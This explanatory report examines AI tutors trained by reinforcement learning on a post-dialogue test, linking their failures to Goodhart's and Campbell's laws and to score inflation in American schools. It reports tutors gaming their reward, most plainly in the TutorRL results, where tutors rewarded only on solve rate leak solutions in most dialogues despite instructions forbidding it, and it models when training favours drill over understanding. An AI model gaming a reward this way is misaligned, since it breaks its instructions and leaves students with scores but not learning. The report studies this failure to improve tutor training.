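# Teaching to the test in AI tutors rewarded on a follow-up problem

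## How a tutoring model is trained on a test that follows the dialogue

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps students work through problems by talking with them. AutoTutor, a system from the early 2000s, already held typed conversations with students, but its developers had to write all its teaching moves, subject knowledge and feedback rules by hand. Large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, removed most of this work. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 studies, points out that a developer can now get a fluent tutor from a single written instruction, and that products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students.

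By default, however, a language model answers rather than teaches. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons. The text that models learn from consists largely of questions followed by answers, and later tuning on human preferences favours replies that help at once, which penalises questions whose value shows only several turns later. A good human tutor often holds the answer back until the student has had a chance to find it. Developers can instruct a model not to reveal the answer, with mixed success. Several research groups therefore let the model tutor a student, test the student afterwards, and train the model to improve the test results.

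The risk in this method is what schools call teaching to the test. If the test is a single follow-up problem, the tutor may learn to prepare students for that problem and little else.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it try different actions and making those that score well more likely in future. The score is called the reward. The policy is the system's rule for choosing its next action in a given situation. In a tutor built on a language model, the policy is the model itself, including the billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, that determine how likely it is to write each next word. An item is a single question on a test, and a domain is the whole body of knowledge and problems that the test samples.

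A student can solve a test item correctly without knowing the domain. One student finds 20 percent of 60 because she understands a percentage as a number of parts in a hundred. She can also work out what share 12 is of 60, or what a coat cost before a discount. Another student has memorised "move the decimal point one place and double". He also gets 12, and he can find 20 percent of any other number, but he can't find 35 percent. He has learned an item-specific procedure, a routine that solves the tested problem and close copies of it but fails when the structure of the problem changes.

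### The training loop

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) built a tutor that later work calls TutorRL. Its training loop is convenient to follow step by step.

The training program first draws a maths problem, which becomes the tutored problem. The problems come from Big-Math, a public collection from which the researchers took 10,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. Each has a single numerical answer and is fairly hard for the student, who solves it unaided in 1 to 60 percent of attempts.

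The tutor and student then talk about the problem for at most 16 turns. The tutor is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model instructed to guide the student and never reveal the answer. The student is also a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It stands in for a human student because training uses dialogues faster than any school could supply them. In about half of the dialogues the student opens with its own attempt, and in the rest the tutor speaks first. One training run covered about a fifth of the training problems with eight dialogues on each, or about 16,000 tutoring sessions. It took around 48 hours and cost about $400 in computing.

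The post-dialogue test follows the last turn. The simulated student receives the transcript, is told that the conversation is over, and is asked to write a complete step-by-step solution to the same problem. It makes eight separate attempts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the known one. The solve rate is the share of correct attempts, and the learning gain is the solve rate after the dialogue minus the solve rate before it.

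"Learning" has a special sense here. The student's weights never change, so it retains nothing from the session once the transcript is removed. Macina and colleagues, who use a similar set-up, describe the student's knowledge as whatever the dialogue in front of it enables it to do.

In the final step, TutorRL uses the test results to update the tutor through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares dialogues on the same problem. The program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each of the eight dialogues and divides the difference by the group's spread. If this score is positive, the program adjusts the weights to make every word the tutor wrote in that dialogue slightly more likely, and if it is negative, slightly less likely. All of the tutor's turns get equal credit, whether or not they helped. The student's ability before the dialogue cancels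 out because it is the same for all eight dialogues. The tutor learns only from differences in reward within a group, so it matters what the reward counts.

### TutorRL's reward and its results

The reward in TutorRL has two main parts (there are also small terms for format and length):

reward = S + (P − 1) × λ

S is the solve rate on the post-dialogue test, a number between 0 and 1. To set P, another language model judges the whole conversation four times, twice on whether the tutor gave too much away and twice on whether its style was suitable. P is 1 if all four verdicts are favourable and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose the penalty weight λ in advance. A dialogue earns S if it passes all four judgements and S minus λ if it does not.

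An invented example shows how λ affects training. Suppose that in three of the eight dialogues the tutor states the solution, and the student then gets every attempt right. In the other five the tutor only guides, and the student gets half the attempts right. With λ at 0, the reward is 1 for telling and 0.5 for guiding. The group average is about 0.69, so the update makes telling more likely and guiding less likely. With λ at 1.5, and judges who catch every case of telling, the reward for telling falls to −0.5, and the update makes guiding more likely and telling less likely. The two rewards are equal at λ = 0.5, which is the amount by which telling raises the solve rate, and with any smaller penalty telling still gets the higher reward.

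Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors at several values of λ and tested them on the 500 held-out problems. Gemma3-27B, a model from a different family, judged whether the tutor had leaked the solution. In this report, such leaking is called solution handover, which means the tutor gives the student the answer or nearly all the work that leads to it.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues with a leaked solution (percent) |
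|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

With λ = 0, training on the solve rate alone roughly tripled the share of leaked solutions, from 29.3 to 89.5 percent, even though the tutor's instructions forbade it to reveal the answer throughout. In one printed dialogue, the problem is to add up all the values of x that satisfy an equation with an exponent. The tutor greets the student, works through the possible cases, and gives the sum, all in its first message. The student can still see that message during the test and so can hardly fail it.

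At λ = 1.5 leaks fall to 5.4 percent and the rise in the solve rate shrinks to 21.2 points. The results in between don't follow a steady trend (a weight of 1.25 produced more leaks than 0.75, and a larger rise), but with one figure per weight this could be noise from run to run. The overall direction is clear enough, and about 15 points of the gain at λ = 0 disappeared once telling was heavily penalized. The remaining 21.2 points are not a measure of understanding, because the test problem is still the tutored problem and the student can still use every hint and partial result from the conversation.

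The leak figures also depend a good deal on the judge. Macina and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TutorRL, later ran a TutorRL tutor in their own environment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge and found that it gave away the solution in 83 percent of dialogues. With the same judge, the figure for the untrained Qwen model was 93 percent, compared with 29.3 percent in the original study. Because the untrained model's figure also rose steeply, the gap between the studies probably reflects the test conditions and a stricter criterion, under which a tutor also fails if it leaves only trivial work for the student.

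Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print a dialogue from the tutor with λ = 0.75 as an example of good guidance, but it shows how hard it is to separate guiding a student from giving away the answer. In the problem, someone gets 9 by pressing the square-root key instead of the squaring key, and the student has to say what the right key would have given. The tutor remarks that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that it is not giving the answer away, and asks for the answer. The student says 81, and the tutor praises them warmly. But the number on the calculator must have been 81, so the right key would have given 81 squared, or 6,561. The tutor therefore gave away a wrong answer, which would lower the solve rate, but neither set of judging criteria covers whether what the tutor said was true.

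### Other rewards in use

TutorRL computes its reward after the conversation ends. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, instead predict only the student's next turn. They collected several candidate replies for each point in a set of maths dialogues, some from human tutors and some from language models of varying quality. They gave each candidate two scores, weighted equally by default. A model of student behaviour estimated the probability that the student's next turn would be correct, and GPT-4o graded the reply against teaching principles such as locating the error and withholding the final answer. The researchers then trained a small model to prefer the better-scoring candidate in each pair, using direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons rather than live conversations.

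On held-out dialogues, the predicted chance of a correct next student turn rose to 0.65 for the trained tutor, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. One published example shows how such a rise can happen. A student is working out Chloe's profit on 50 dozen strawberries, which she buys at $50 a dozen and sells at $30 per half dozen, but has forgotten to subtract the cost. The predicted chance of a correct reply is 0.33 after the human tutor points this out and says to try again, and 0.84 after the trained tutor asks what $50 divided by 2 is.

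Scarlatos and colleagues describe this as posing concrete and feasible tasks, and they consider it the main way their tutor achieves higher scores. Breaking a step that is too hard into one that a student can manage is ordinary good teaching, and the grading by GPT-4o discourages trivial questions. Two university students who compared the replies also rated the trained tutor above GPT-4o, although they hardly agreed on which reply was most likely to draw a correct response. But the predicted chance of a correct response rises whether the question is easier or the student is more capable. The score does not depend on whether the student can later do the whole problem alone, and Scarlatos and colleagues leave performance on post-dialogue assessments to future work.

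*Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) rewards the outcome of the whole conversation, but on an even narrower set of problems. The tutor receives +1 if the simulated student solves the target problem within the dialogue and −1 if the turns run out first, with a discount that makes an early solution worth more than a late one. The policy chooses among four moves (instruct, encourage, bring the student back to the task, ask a question), and a language model puts the chosen move into words. A language model also wrote both sides of the 3,000 initial training conversations, which are all about the same exam problem on average speed. A policy trained on such data may have learned how to teach, or only which moves get this kind of student through this problem, and success on the target problem doesn't show which.

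*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same pattern outside mathematics, training a chess tutor on positions in which a real player made a bad move. The tutor explains what went wrong, a simulated student reads the explanation and moves again from the same position, and the chess engine Stockfish rates how much better the new move is. Two further checks scale this reward down if the explanation strays from the intended teaching style or misdescribes the board.

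This work stands out for the care put into its simulated student, which Yang and colleagues trained on records of real games so that it makes human mistakes before it receives help. Chess players found no misleading factual error in 90.5 percent of the trained tutor's responses, compared with 75.7 percent before the reinforcement learning, and they rated its guidance somewhat higher. They were rating the explanations, not the progress of anyone who had read them. The reward covers only a single revised move, made immediately and with the advice in view. For further work, Yang and colleagues suggest studying how students acquire, retain and forget knowledge over many sessions.

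Rewards this narrow have practical advantages. A program can check a number or a chess move exactly and within seconds, and when the result comes right after the tutor's words, it is fairly clear which words deserve credit. Adak and colleagues say that frequent, local rewards are easy to learn from but also easy to exploit, while delayed outcomes are closer to real learning but are noisy and depend on the quality of the simulated student. Most of the field still uses frequent, local rewards. Of the 88 studies in their survey, 15 train a tutor's policy, ten measure learning in people, and one has evidence of transfer to new material or of retention after a delay. Many of the other studies did not try to show such effects, so the figures are not a count of failures, but they do indicate how little is known about the lasting effects of these tutors. Macina and colleagues have since used an unseen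 variant of the problem as the test, with the tutor's words hidden.

### An answer, a routine and an idea

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the proper test of whether someone has learned a topic is a delayed one that requires the student to transfer what they learned. They leave this more precise but much later signal to future work. They also note that nobody has yet checked their results with real students.

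Transfer matters because students who pass may have learned quite different things from the tutor. In the problem about Chloe's strawberries, for example, a student may have learned only that the answer is $500. That student can answer the same question again but can't solve it once the price changes.

The tutor may instead teach the student a routine: double the price of the half dozen, subtract the cost of the dozen, and multiply by the number of dozens. This is more useful because the student can also use it to solve a near-transfer item, an unseen problem with the same solution structure but different numbers or a different story, such as candles that cost $40 a dozen and sell at $25 for six.

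Or the tutor may leave the student with an idea, that cost and takings can only be compared once both refer to the same quantity. A student who has grasped this can handle a far-transfer item, an unseen problem that needs the same idea in a different structure, format or context. For example, what would Chloe have to charge for half a dozen to make $20 on every dozen? The student adds $20 to the cost of $50 and divides the $70 between two half dozens to get $35. The routine does not work here, because it begins by doubling a price that the question does not give. On a post-dialogue test that repeats the tutored problem, all three students write $500, and the tutor earns the same reward for each unless a judge objects to how the first student got the answer.

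## Why a narrow test can pay for drill instead of understanding

A tutor can earn the same reward by teaching an answer, a routine or an idea. It can state an answer in one turn and explain a routine in two or three, but an idea may take the whole conversation, and the student may still not have grasped it at the end. Because the number of turns is limited, dialogues that teach a routine may often lead to better test results than dialogues that explain the idea, and training makes the higher-scoring dialogues more likely.

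A short algebra problem makes the comparison exact. If m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, meaning that the equation is true when x = m, what is m² − 2m + 1?

The tutor can state the answer, 8. It can also teach a trick: flip the sign of the constant at the end of the equation (−7) and add the number at the end of the expression, which gives 7 + 1 = 8. Or it can explain why the trick works. Because m is a root, m² − 2m − 7 = 0, so m² − 2m = 7. The student can write 7 wherever m² − 2m appears, which here gives 7 + 1.

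Suppose the numbers change. If r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0, what is r² − 5r + 10? A student who has only heard "8" can't answer. A student taught the trick gets the correct answer, 4 + 10 = 14, and so does a student given the explanation. Macina and colleagues test students on near-transfer items like this one.

The trick stops working when the expression has a different structure. For 3m² − 6m + 1, with the original equation, it gives 8 again, which is wrong. A student who knows that m² − 2m is 7 can see that 3m² − 6m is three times as much, so the answer is 21 + 1 = 22. For m − 7/m the trick gives nothing at all, because there is no number at the end to add. But 7 is the same as m² − 2m, and dividing that by m leaves m − 2, so the expression equals m − (m − 2), or 2. (The division is allowed because m can't be 0, which would turn the equation into −7 = 0.)

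| Test item | Correct answer | Student heard the answer | Student learned the trick | Student learned that m² − 2m = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m² − 2m + 1 | 8 | solves it | solves it | solves it |
| r² − 5r + 10, new equation | 14 | fails | solves it | solves it |
| 3m² − 6m + 1 | 22 | fails | fails, writes 8 | can solve it |
| m − 7/m | 2 | fails | fails | can solve it |

The last column shows what the lesson makes possible, but the student may still miss the factor of 3. For m − 7/m, she has to use the equality backwards, which many students would not think of. A student who already knows the quadratic formula can find m = 1 ± √8 and work out every answer the long way, whatever the tutor taught. A post-dialogue test on the second item would identify only the student who was handed the answer.

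### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Schools and governments had this problem long before anyone trained a tutor by reinforcement learning. Campbell (1979), an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate public programmes, described the general pattern, now known as Campbell's law, in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*. He wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". So the law predicts that the number becomes a worse guide and that the activity it measures also gets worse.

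Campbell's clearest example from education is an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra lessons to undereducated children. The contractors were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose, and an outside evaluator found them teaching the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test. Campbell reports that most people found teaching the answers scandalous but disagreed about whether contractors could coach pupils on similar items from other tests. In the algebra example, teaching the answers is like telling the student "8", and the disputed coaching is close to teaching the trick.

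Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators of what pupils know when teachers teach normally, for general competence, but that they lose this value when the score becomes the goal. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. Some of it concerns Soviet factories, where officials tried several production targets in turn. Nail factories made the largest nails they could when the target was total weight, and the smallest when it was the number of nails. Changing the target only changed which nails were overproduced, and the same could happen when a developer replaces one predictable test problem with another.

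An AI tutor can't game its measure in all the ways Campbell describes. He mentions rumours that some programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger. He also describes an employment office whose staff concentrated on the easiest cases once they were rated on how many people they placed in jobs. In TutorRL, the training program chooses the problem and measures the student's starting solve rate, so the tutor can only change what happens in the dialogue.

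Campbell was writing about people with jobs and money at stake. A language model has neither, but training strengthens whatever behavior came before a good score, so a similar distortion can appear without anyone intending it. Researchers interviewed by the University of Bonn (2023) compared such failures across many fields and concluded that a general principle of information and control underlies them. In one of their examples, from colonial Hanoi, the French government paid a reward for every rat tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the city, presumably because the catchers had released them to breed.

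Goodhart's law, which many writers treat as the same idea as Campbell's, was originally a claim about statistics. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he said that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). For example, if prices have followed the money supply for years, a central bank may try to control prices by controlling the money supply, and then find that the two no longer move together. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that Campbell and Goodhart found the problem independently, Campbell first.

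Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be genuine. It depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and it can fail when those change. The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is later than Goodhart's own. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, credits it to Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about examination results.

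Students who can find m² − 2m + 1 after ordinary lessons probably understand what a root is, so the problem is a sensible choice of test. Once the tutor's training depends on that problem, students may solve it for other reasons, and the solve rate no longer shows who understands, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Campbell's law also covers the effect on the lessons, which may get worse once the score is rewarded. A developer can get a better measure of understanding by testing students on other problems afterwards, but the tutor will keep teaching the trick until someone trains it differently.

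### How a reward moves effort between tasks

Neither law predicts how large the damage will be, or when a reward on a partial measure is still worth having. Economists study these questions as the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics, who preferred a fixed salary, expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing in order to teach the basic skills on the exam. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to the state's basic-skills test to improve her rating.

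In their model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. The school pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each point on the test. It wants both kinds of teaching, but it can only pay for the kind it can see. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per point is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of one more unit on higher-order thinking. d is the amount of higher-order teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic skills. (Holmstrom and Milgrom write d as a ratio of two derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort.) An extra unit of basic skills therefore gains the school B₁ and loses it B₂ × d, for a net gain of B₁ − B₂ × d. The formula sets the bonus equal to this net gain because the teacher adds effort until the cost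 of one more unit equals the bonus.

Suppose that a unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1 to the school. If the teacher drops half a unit of higher-order teaching for each unit of basic skills she teaches, the best bonus is 0.5. If she drops a full unit, the best bonus is zero. The two kinds of teaching can also support each other, because students who calculate fluently may be easier to teach to reason. If each unit of basic skills adds half a unit of higher-order teaching, the best bonus is 1.5, more than the measured skill is worth by itself. So whether a narrow reward does harm depends on whether the teaching it rewards displaces or supports the other kind, which has to be found by observation because the model doesn't determine it.

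Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a contractor who renovates a house. The customer can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and the job is worthless without care. Any bonus for speed then draws all of his attention to speed, so the customer does best to pay a fixed price, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. But the result assumes that a person in the contractor's position will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed price and divide it as the customer prefers.

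A tutor's turns fit the first part of this model well, because a turn used to practise the trick can't also be used to explain why it works. One effect of this kind has already appeared in a trained tutor. Macina and colleagues report that rewarding only cognitive gains left their tutor weak at encouragement and building rapport, because the reward didn't include either.

A teacher on a fixed salary can still want her students to understand, but fixed pay has no useful equivalent in training an AI tutor. The tutor learns only from differences in reward, so it doesn't change if all its dialogues earn the same reward.

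Another remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom describe is to make the competing activity less rewarding. TutorRL's penalty for giving too much away makes telling less rewarding. But a tutor that patiently leads a student through the sign-flipping trick, asking a question at every step, could satisfy the judges completely, so the penalty doesn't reduce the reward for drill.

### When drill earns more than general teaching

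A small model shows when training would favour drill. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has estimated them for a real tutor. At the start, the student has a 0.20 chance of solving any item in the domain. The tutor can use each turn in one of two ways:

- A turn of drill adds a = 0.10 to the chance of solving any item that the routine covers, and nothing on other items.
- A turn of general teaching adds b = 0.06 to the chance of solving every item.

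Drill is faster where it works, as the sign-flipping trick is faster to learn than the reason behind it. Let c be the share of the test items that the routine covers. Averaged over the whole test, a turn of drill adds c × a, because it helps on only that share of the items, and a turn of general teaching adds b. Drill therefore earns more when

c × a > b, or c > b/a = 0.06/0.10 = 0.6

The coverage threshold is 60 percent. The tutor gets the best result by using every turn for drill if the routine covers more of the test than that, and no turns for drill if it covers less. Mixing drill with general teaching has no advantage, because replacing one turn of general teaching with drill always changes the expected score by the same amount, c × a − b.

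After five turns, the chances of success are as follows.

| Items | Before the dialogue | After five turns of drill | After five turns of general teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested item (c = 1) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The domain (c = 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the routine covers 20 percent of the domain. Drill raises the chance of success on those items from 0.20 to 0.70 and leaves it at 0.20 on the other 80 percent, so the average across the domain is 0.30. The rewarded score rises by 50 percentage points, while success in the domain rises by 10. Researchers who study school tests call this kind of gap score inflation and have found it in real schools.

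If half of the dialogues in a group used drill and half used general teaching, the training update would favour drill, even though the students who got general teaching could now solve many more of the problems in the domain.

GRPO also divides each difference by the spread within the group, so a small advantage can produce as strong an update as a large one. With c at 0.65, drill would earn 0.525 and general teaching 0.50, and without noise the update would be as strong as before. But in real groups, with eight attempts per dialogue, chance alone typically moves the solve rate by about 0.18 in either direction, which hides a gap of 0.025 in any single group. The gap would affect the tutor only gradually, over many groups.

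The threshold depends on the share of the test that the routine covers, not on the number of items. A test of twenty problems that all ask for m² − 2m plus some number has a coverage of 1, the same as a test with one such problem. A single problem drawn at random from the whole domain has an expected coverage of 0.2, so on average it rewards general teaching, although any one result is a matter of luck. A follow-up test is therefore risky when the tutor can learn what kind of problem is coming. The trick covers two of the four items in the algebra table, so c is 0.5. On a test of those four items, five turns of drill would earn 0.45 and five turns of general teaching would earn 0.50.

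Coverage also depends on the choice of domain. The trick covers all of a course on expressions of the form m² − 2m plus a number, but very little of a course on quadratic equations in general. Someone has to decide what the test is meant to represent before anyone can say that a tutor teaches too narrowly.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result. It assumes that gains never shrink, so eight turns of drill would raise the student's chance of success on the covered items to 1.0, and a ninth would raise it above 1.0. Real practice usually helps less each time. The best plan for the test would then be to drill until another turn adds less than 0.06 and use the remaining turns for general teaching. The student may also come to understand suddenly, after several turns of explanation that seem to achieve nothing. In a short dialogue, the tutor might stop before that point,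 and the explanation would then count as a failure in training.

Drill may also affect the items that the routine doesn't cover. Suppose practising the trick makes a student more comfortable with such expressions and adds 0.03 per turn on the other items. The threshold then falls from 0.6 to about 0.43, so more tests favour drill. But drill also does less harm, because five turns now raise the student's average in the whole domain to 0.42 instead of 0.30. Drill could also make the student worse on those other items. A student who has learned to flip the sign may write 8 for 3m² − 6m + 1, when she might otherwise have stopped to think. If each turn of drill subtracts 0.02 on those items, five turns raise her average in the domain only from 0.20 to 0.22.

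The model also leaves out forgetting and assumes that the tutor tries both kinds of teaching. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the sampled dialogues.

### The case for a narrow test

All tests are narrow in that they contain far fewer items than the domain they cover, and teaching aimed at a test isn't always bad. James Popham, an American specialist in testing, separated good from bad test-focused teaching in *Teaching to the Test?* (2001), an ASCD article for teachers. He calls it curriculum-teaching when the teacher aims at the knowledge or skills the test represents, and item-teaching when the teacher uses the actual test items or close copies of them. In one of his examples of a close copy, the test question is about Gloria, who has 14 pears and eats 3, and the teacher's practice question is about Joe, who has 14 bananas and eats 3.

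Popham's other example shows why a small test can still be useful. A vocabulary test has 25 words from a list of 500. If a student knows 60 percent of the 25, she probably knows about 60 percent of the 500, as long as nobody singled out the tested words for practice. If the teacher copies the test and drills those 25 words, next year's scores on the same test will be almost useless for estimating how many of the other 475 words students know.

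He blames vague test descriptions as well as teachers. Many tests are described so vaguely that a teacher who wants to teach the underlying skill can't find out what it is, which leaves the test items as the only clear target. He recommends describing the content in enough detail that teachers can plan lessons around it. Hawaii, for example, reduced and clarified its standards and had a contractor write each test item for one standard. Committees then considered whether most students would answer each item correctly after effective teaching on that standard.

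A solve rate is even less informative than the descriptions Popham complains about, because it is a single number that doesn't show that m² − 2m + 1 represents a larger set of problems about roots. A developer can describe that larger set in the tutor's instructions, but the update still depends only on the reward. Popham found no practical way to detect item-teaching in schools, partly because teachers can erase a blackboard or behave differently when the principal visits. Developers have an advantage here because they have the transcript of every training dialogue, but someone still has to judge whether an explanation teaches a trick or an idea.

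Carnegie Foundation's *Teaching to the Test* describes a continuum from lessons built around curriculum objectives to drilling the actual test items. The sign-flipping trick falls in between, since it works for any equation and expression of the right form. Brookings' *Teaching to the test* adds that the worry should shrink as tests get better. A test that rigorously measures what students ought to learn is a welcome influence on teaching, and can keep weaker students from being left behind by teachers who expect little of them. For a tutor, this is an argument for keeping the reward and improving the test problem.

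Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, makes a different argument that supports predictable tests, even narrow ones. He compares testing to catching speeding drivers and concludes that the best rules depend on how difficult it is to learn and to monitor learning. For students who find learning hard, he recommends announcing exactly what the test will require.

Suppose a course has ten topics, the test covers one of them, and a correct answer is worth 10 units of effort to the student. Learning a topic takes a strong student 0.5 units and a weak student 2. If the school doesn't announce the topic, each one has a one in ten chance of being on the test, so learning it is worth 1 unit on average. The strong student therefore learns all ten topics, and the weak student learns none. If the school announces the topic, learning it is worth 10 units, and both students learn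 only that topic. The announcement leads the weak student to learn one more topic and the strong student to learn nine fewer.

In this example, the student decides whether the effort is worthwhile. A simulated student reads whatever the tutor writes, so the argument doesn't apply directly to a tutor's training. But a test can still be too varied and difficult for the tutor to learn from. If the student fails the test problems after every dialogue in the group, all eight rewards are zero, and training has no differences in reward to use. An easier and more predictable test produces those differences, so it may be a reasonable place to start with a weak tutor.

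The coverage threshold applies to the domain as well as to the test, so drill is better for the student whenever the routine covers more than b/a of the domain. The test therefore rewards the wrong kind of teaching only when b/a lies between the routine's coverage of the domain and its coverage of the tested item, as 0.6 lies between 0.2 and 1. For a student who gains only 0.01 from each turn of general teaching, b/a is 0.1. Five turns of drill bring her to 0.30 in the domain, while five turns of general teaching bring her to 0.25, so drilling her is the right choice, at least for one short session.

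After eight turns of drill, she can solve every item the routine covers, and more drill leaves her average in the domain at 0.36. General teaching raises that average by 0.01 a turn, so it reaches 0.36 after 16 turns and keeps rising.

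## What happened in schools judged by predictable tests

The coverage model shows when drill would be worthwhile, but its numbers are invented, and real teachers might not respond to a test as it assumes. Schools offer decades of evidence on how they do respond. Since the late 1970s, American states and districts have attached more and more consequences to standardised tests. Students may have to pass one to graduate or move up a grade, and a school with low scores may lose its staff. Testing specialists call these high-stakes tests. Many of them change little from year to year, so teachers can predict what will be on them.

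### Seven ways to raise a score

Daniel Koretz, a Harvard specialist in educational testing, has spent much of his career studying whether gains on such tests are real. In *Measuring Up* (2008), he distinguishes seven ways teachers can raise scores. The invented examples below assume a yearly maths test that always includes a question on the area of a rectangle with two sides labelled, and never includes triangles.

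| Response | Example | Is the gain real? |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching more | The teacher adds an hour of maths a week | Usually |
| Working harder | She marks every piece of homework | Usually |
| Teaching more effectively | She finds a clearer way to explain area | Usually |
| Reallocation | She drops triangles and spends the time on rectangles | Depends on what she drops |
| Alignment | The school rewrites its maths plan to match the official standards and the test | Depends on what the school drops |
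| Coaching | She tells students to multiply the two numbers printed beside the figure | Rarely |
| Cheating | She corrects the answer sheets | No |

Reallocation can inflate scores even when students learn what the teacher teaches. Suppose a course has ten equally important topics, the test covers five, and students know 60 percent of each. The teacher moves time from the untested topics to the tested ones, and students now know 80 percent of the tested topics and 40 percent of the others. The test score has risen from 60 to 80, but the average over the whole course is still 60. The score is misleading only because people read it as a measure of the whole course. If the untested topics were unimportant, the same shift would be an improvement.

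Koretz warns that alignment is still a form of reallocation, even though it sounds safer because the teacher is following official standards. Spending more time on the favoured material means taking time from other material.

Coaching depends on details of the test that have little to do with the subject. A student who finds area by multiplying the two printed numbers gets every rectangle right, but she can't use that method on a square with only one side labelled. A little coaching does no harm, since a child who has never seen a multiple-choice question may score below what she knows until someone explains how to answer one.

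### A district that changed its test

Researchers can check a gain in test scores by giving students a second test on the same subject that they haven't been prepared for. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this with third-graders in a large, poor city district that they agreed not to name. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C, until spring 1986, then switched to a competing test, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 students in 36 schools.

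The scores are grade equivalents, which express a result as a school year and month. An average American third-grader tested in spring scores 3.7. The table gives the score of the median school.

| Subject | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the district replaced Test C with Test B, and three years later they were back at their earlier level. But on Test C, the students of 1990 were four months behind those of 1986. This was probably because the 1986 scores already reflected a good deal of preparation for Test C and teachers had since turned to preparing students for Test B, not because students had become worse at mathematics.

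About 750 students took both tests in 1990, which allows a cleaner comparison. In mathematics, the median student scored at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C. In vocabulary, the median student scored at the 48th and 35th. The gap was smallest in reading, at the 42nd and 38th, but reading scores on Test B had hardly risen since 1987, so there was little recent gain that could have been inflated.

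Koretz and colleagues also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but used different kinds of questions, including open-ended ones and ones with more than one correct answer. These questions are harder for everyone, so the researchers first used students in two other districts to put the two tests on a common scale. Even after this adjustment, students in the city district scored 15 percentile points lower on the new test in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading.

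The researchers gave another group of students a parallel form of Test B, with different questions built to the same plan. The median student scored at the 78th percentile in mathematics on both forms. Preparation for Test B therefore carried over to new questions of the same kind, though much less well to Test C. The parallel form alone would not have revealed a problem in this district. For an AI tutor, the equivalent check is a follow-up problem with the same structure and new numbers.

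These are preliminary results from one grade in one district, and the researchers inferred what teachers were doing from the scores. They did look for other explanations. Test C scores tended to fall more in schools where minority enrolment had grown, but average minority enrolment had barely changed, so it can't explain the overall fall.

### Texas and Chicago

Researchers can check a whole state's test results against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that has no consequences for students or schools. Each student answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover much more of a subject than one student could get through. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared NAEP results with those of the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Texan students had to pass the TAAS to graduate, and the results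 affected how the state judged teachers and principals. The state published the questions after each test and wrote new ones every year, but the new questions looked much like the old ones.

Klein and colleagues measured gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores spread. For scale, a reduction in class size in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, close to the national trend, and by 0.31 to 0.49 on the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group. Fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP, clearly faster than in the rest of the country, but the gains on the TAAS were larger.

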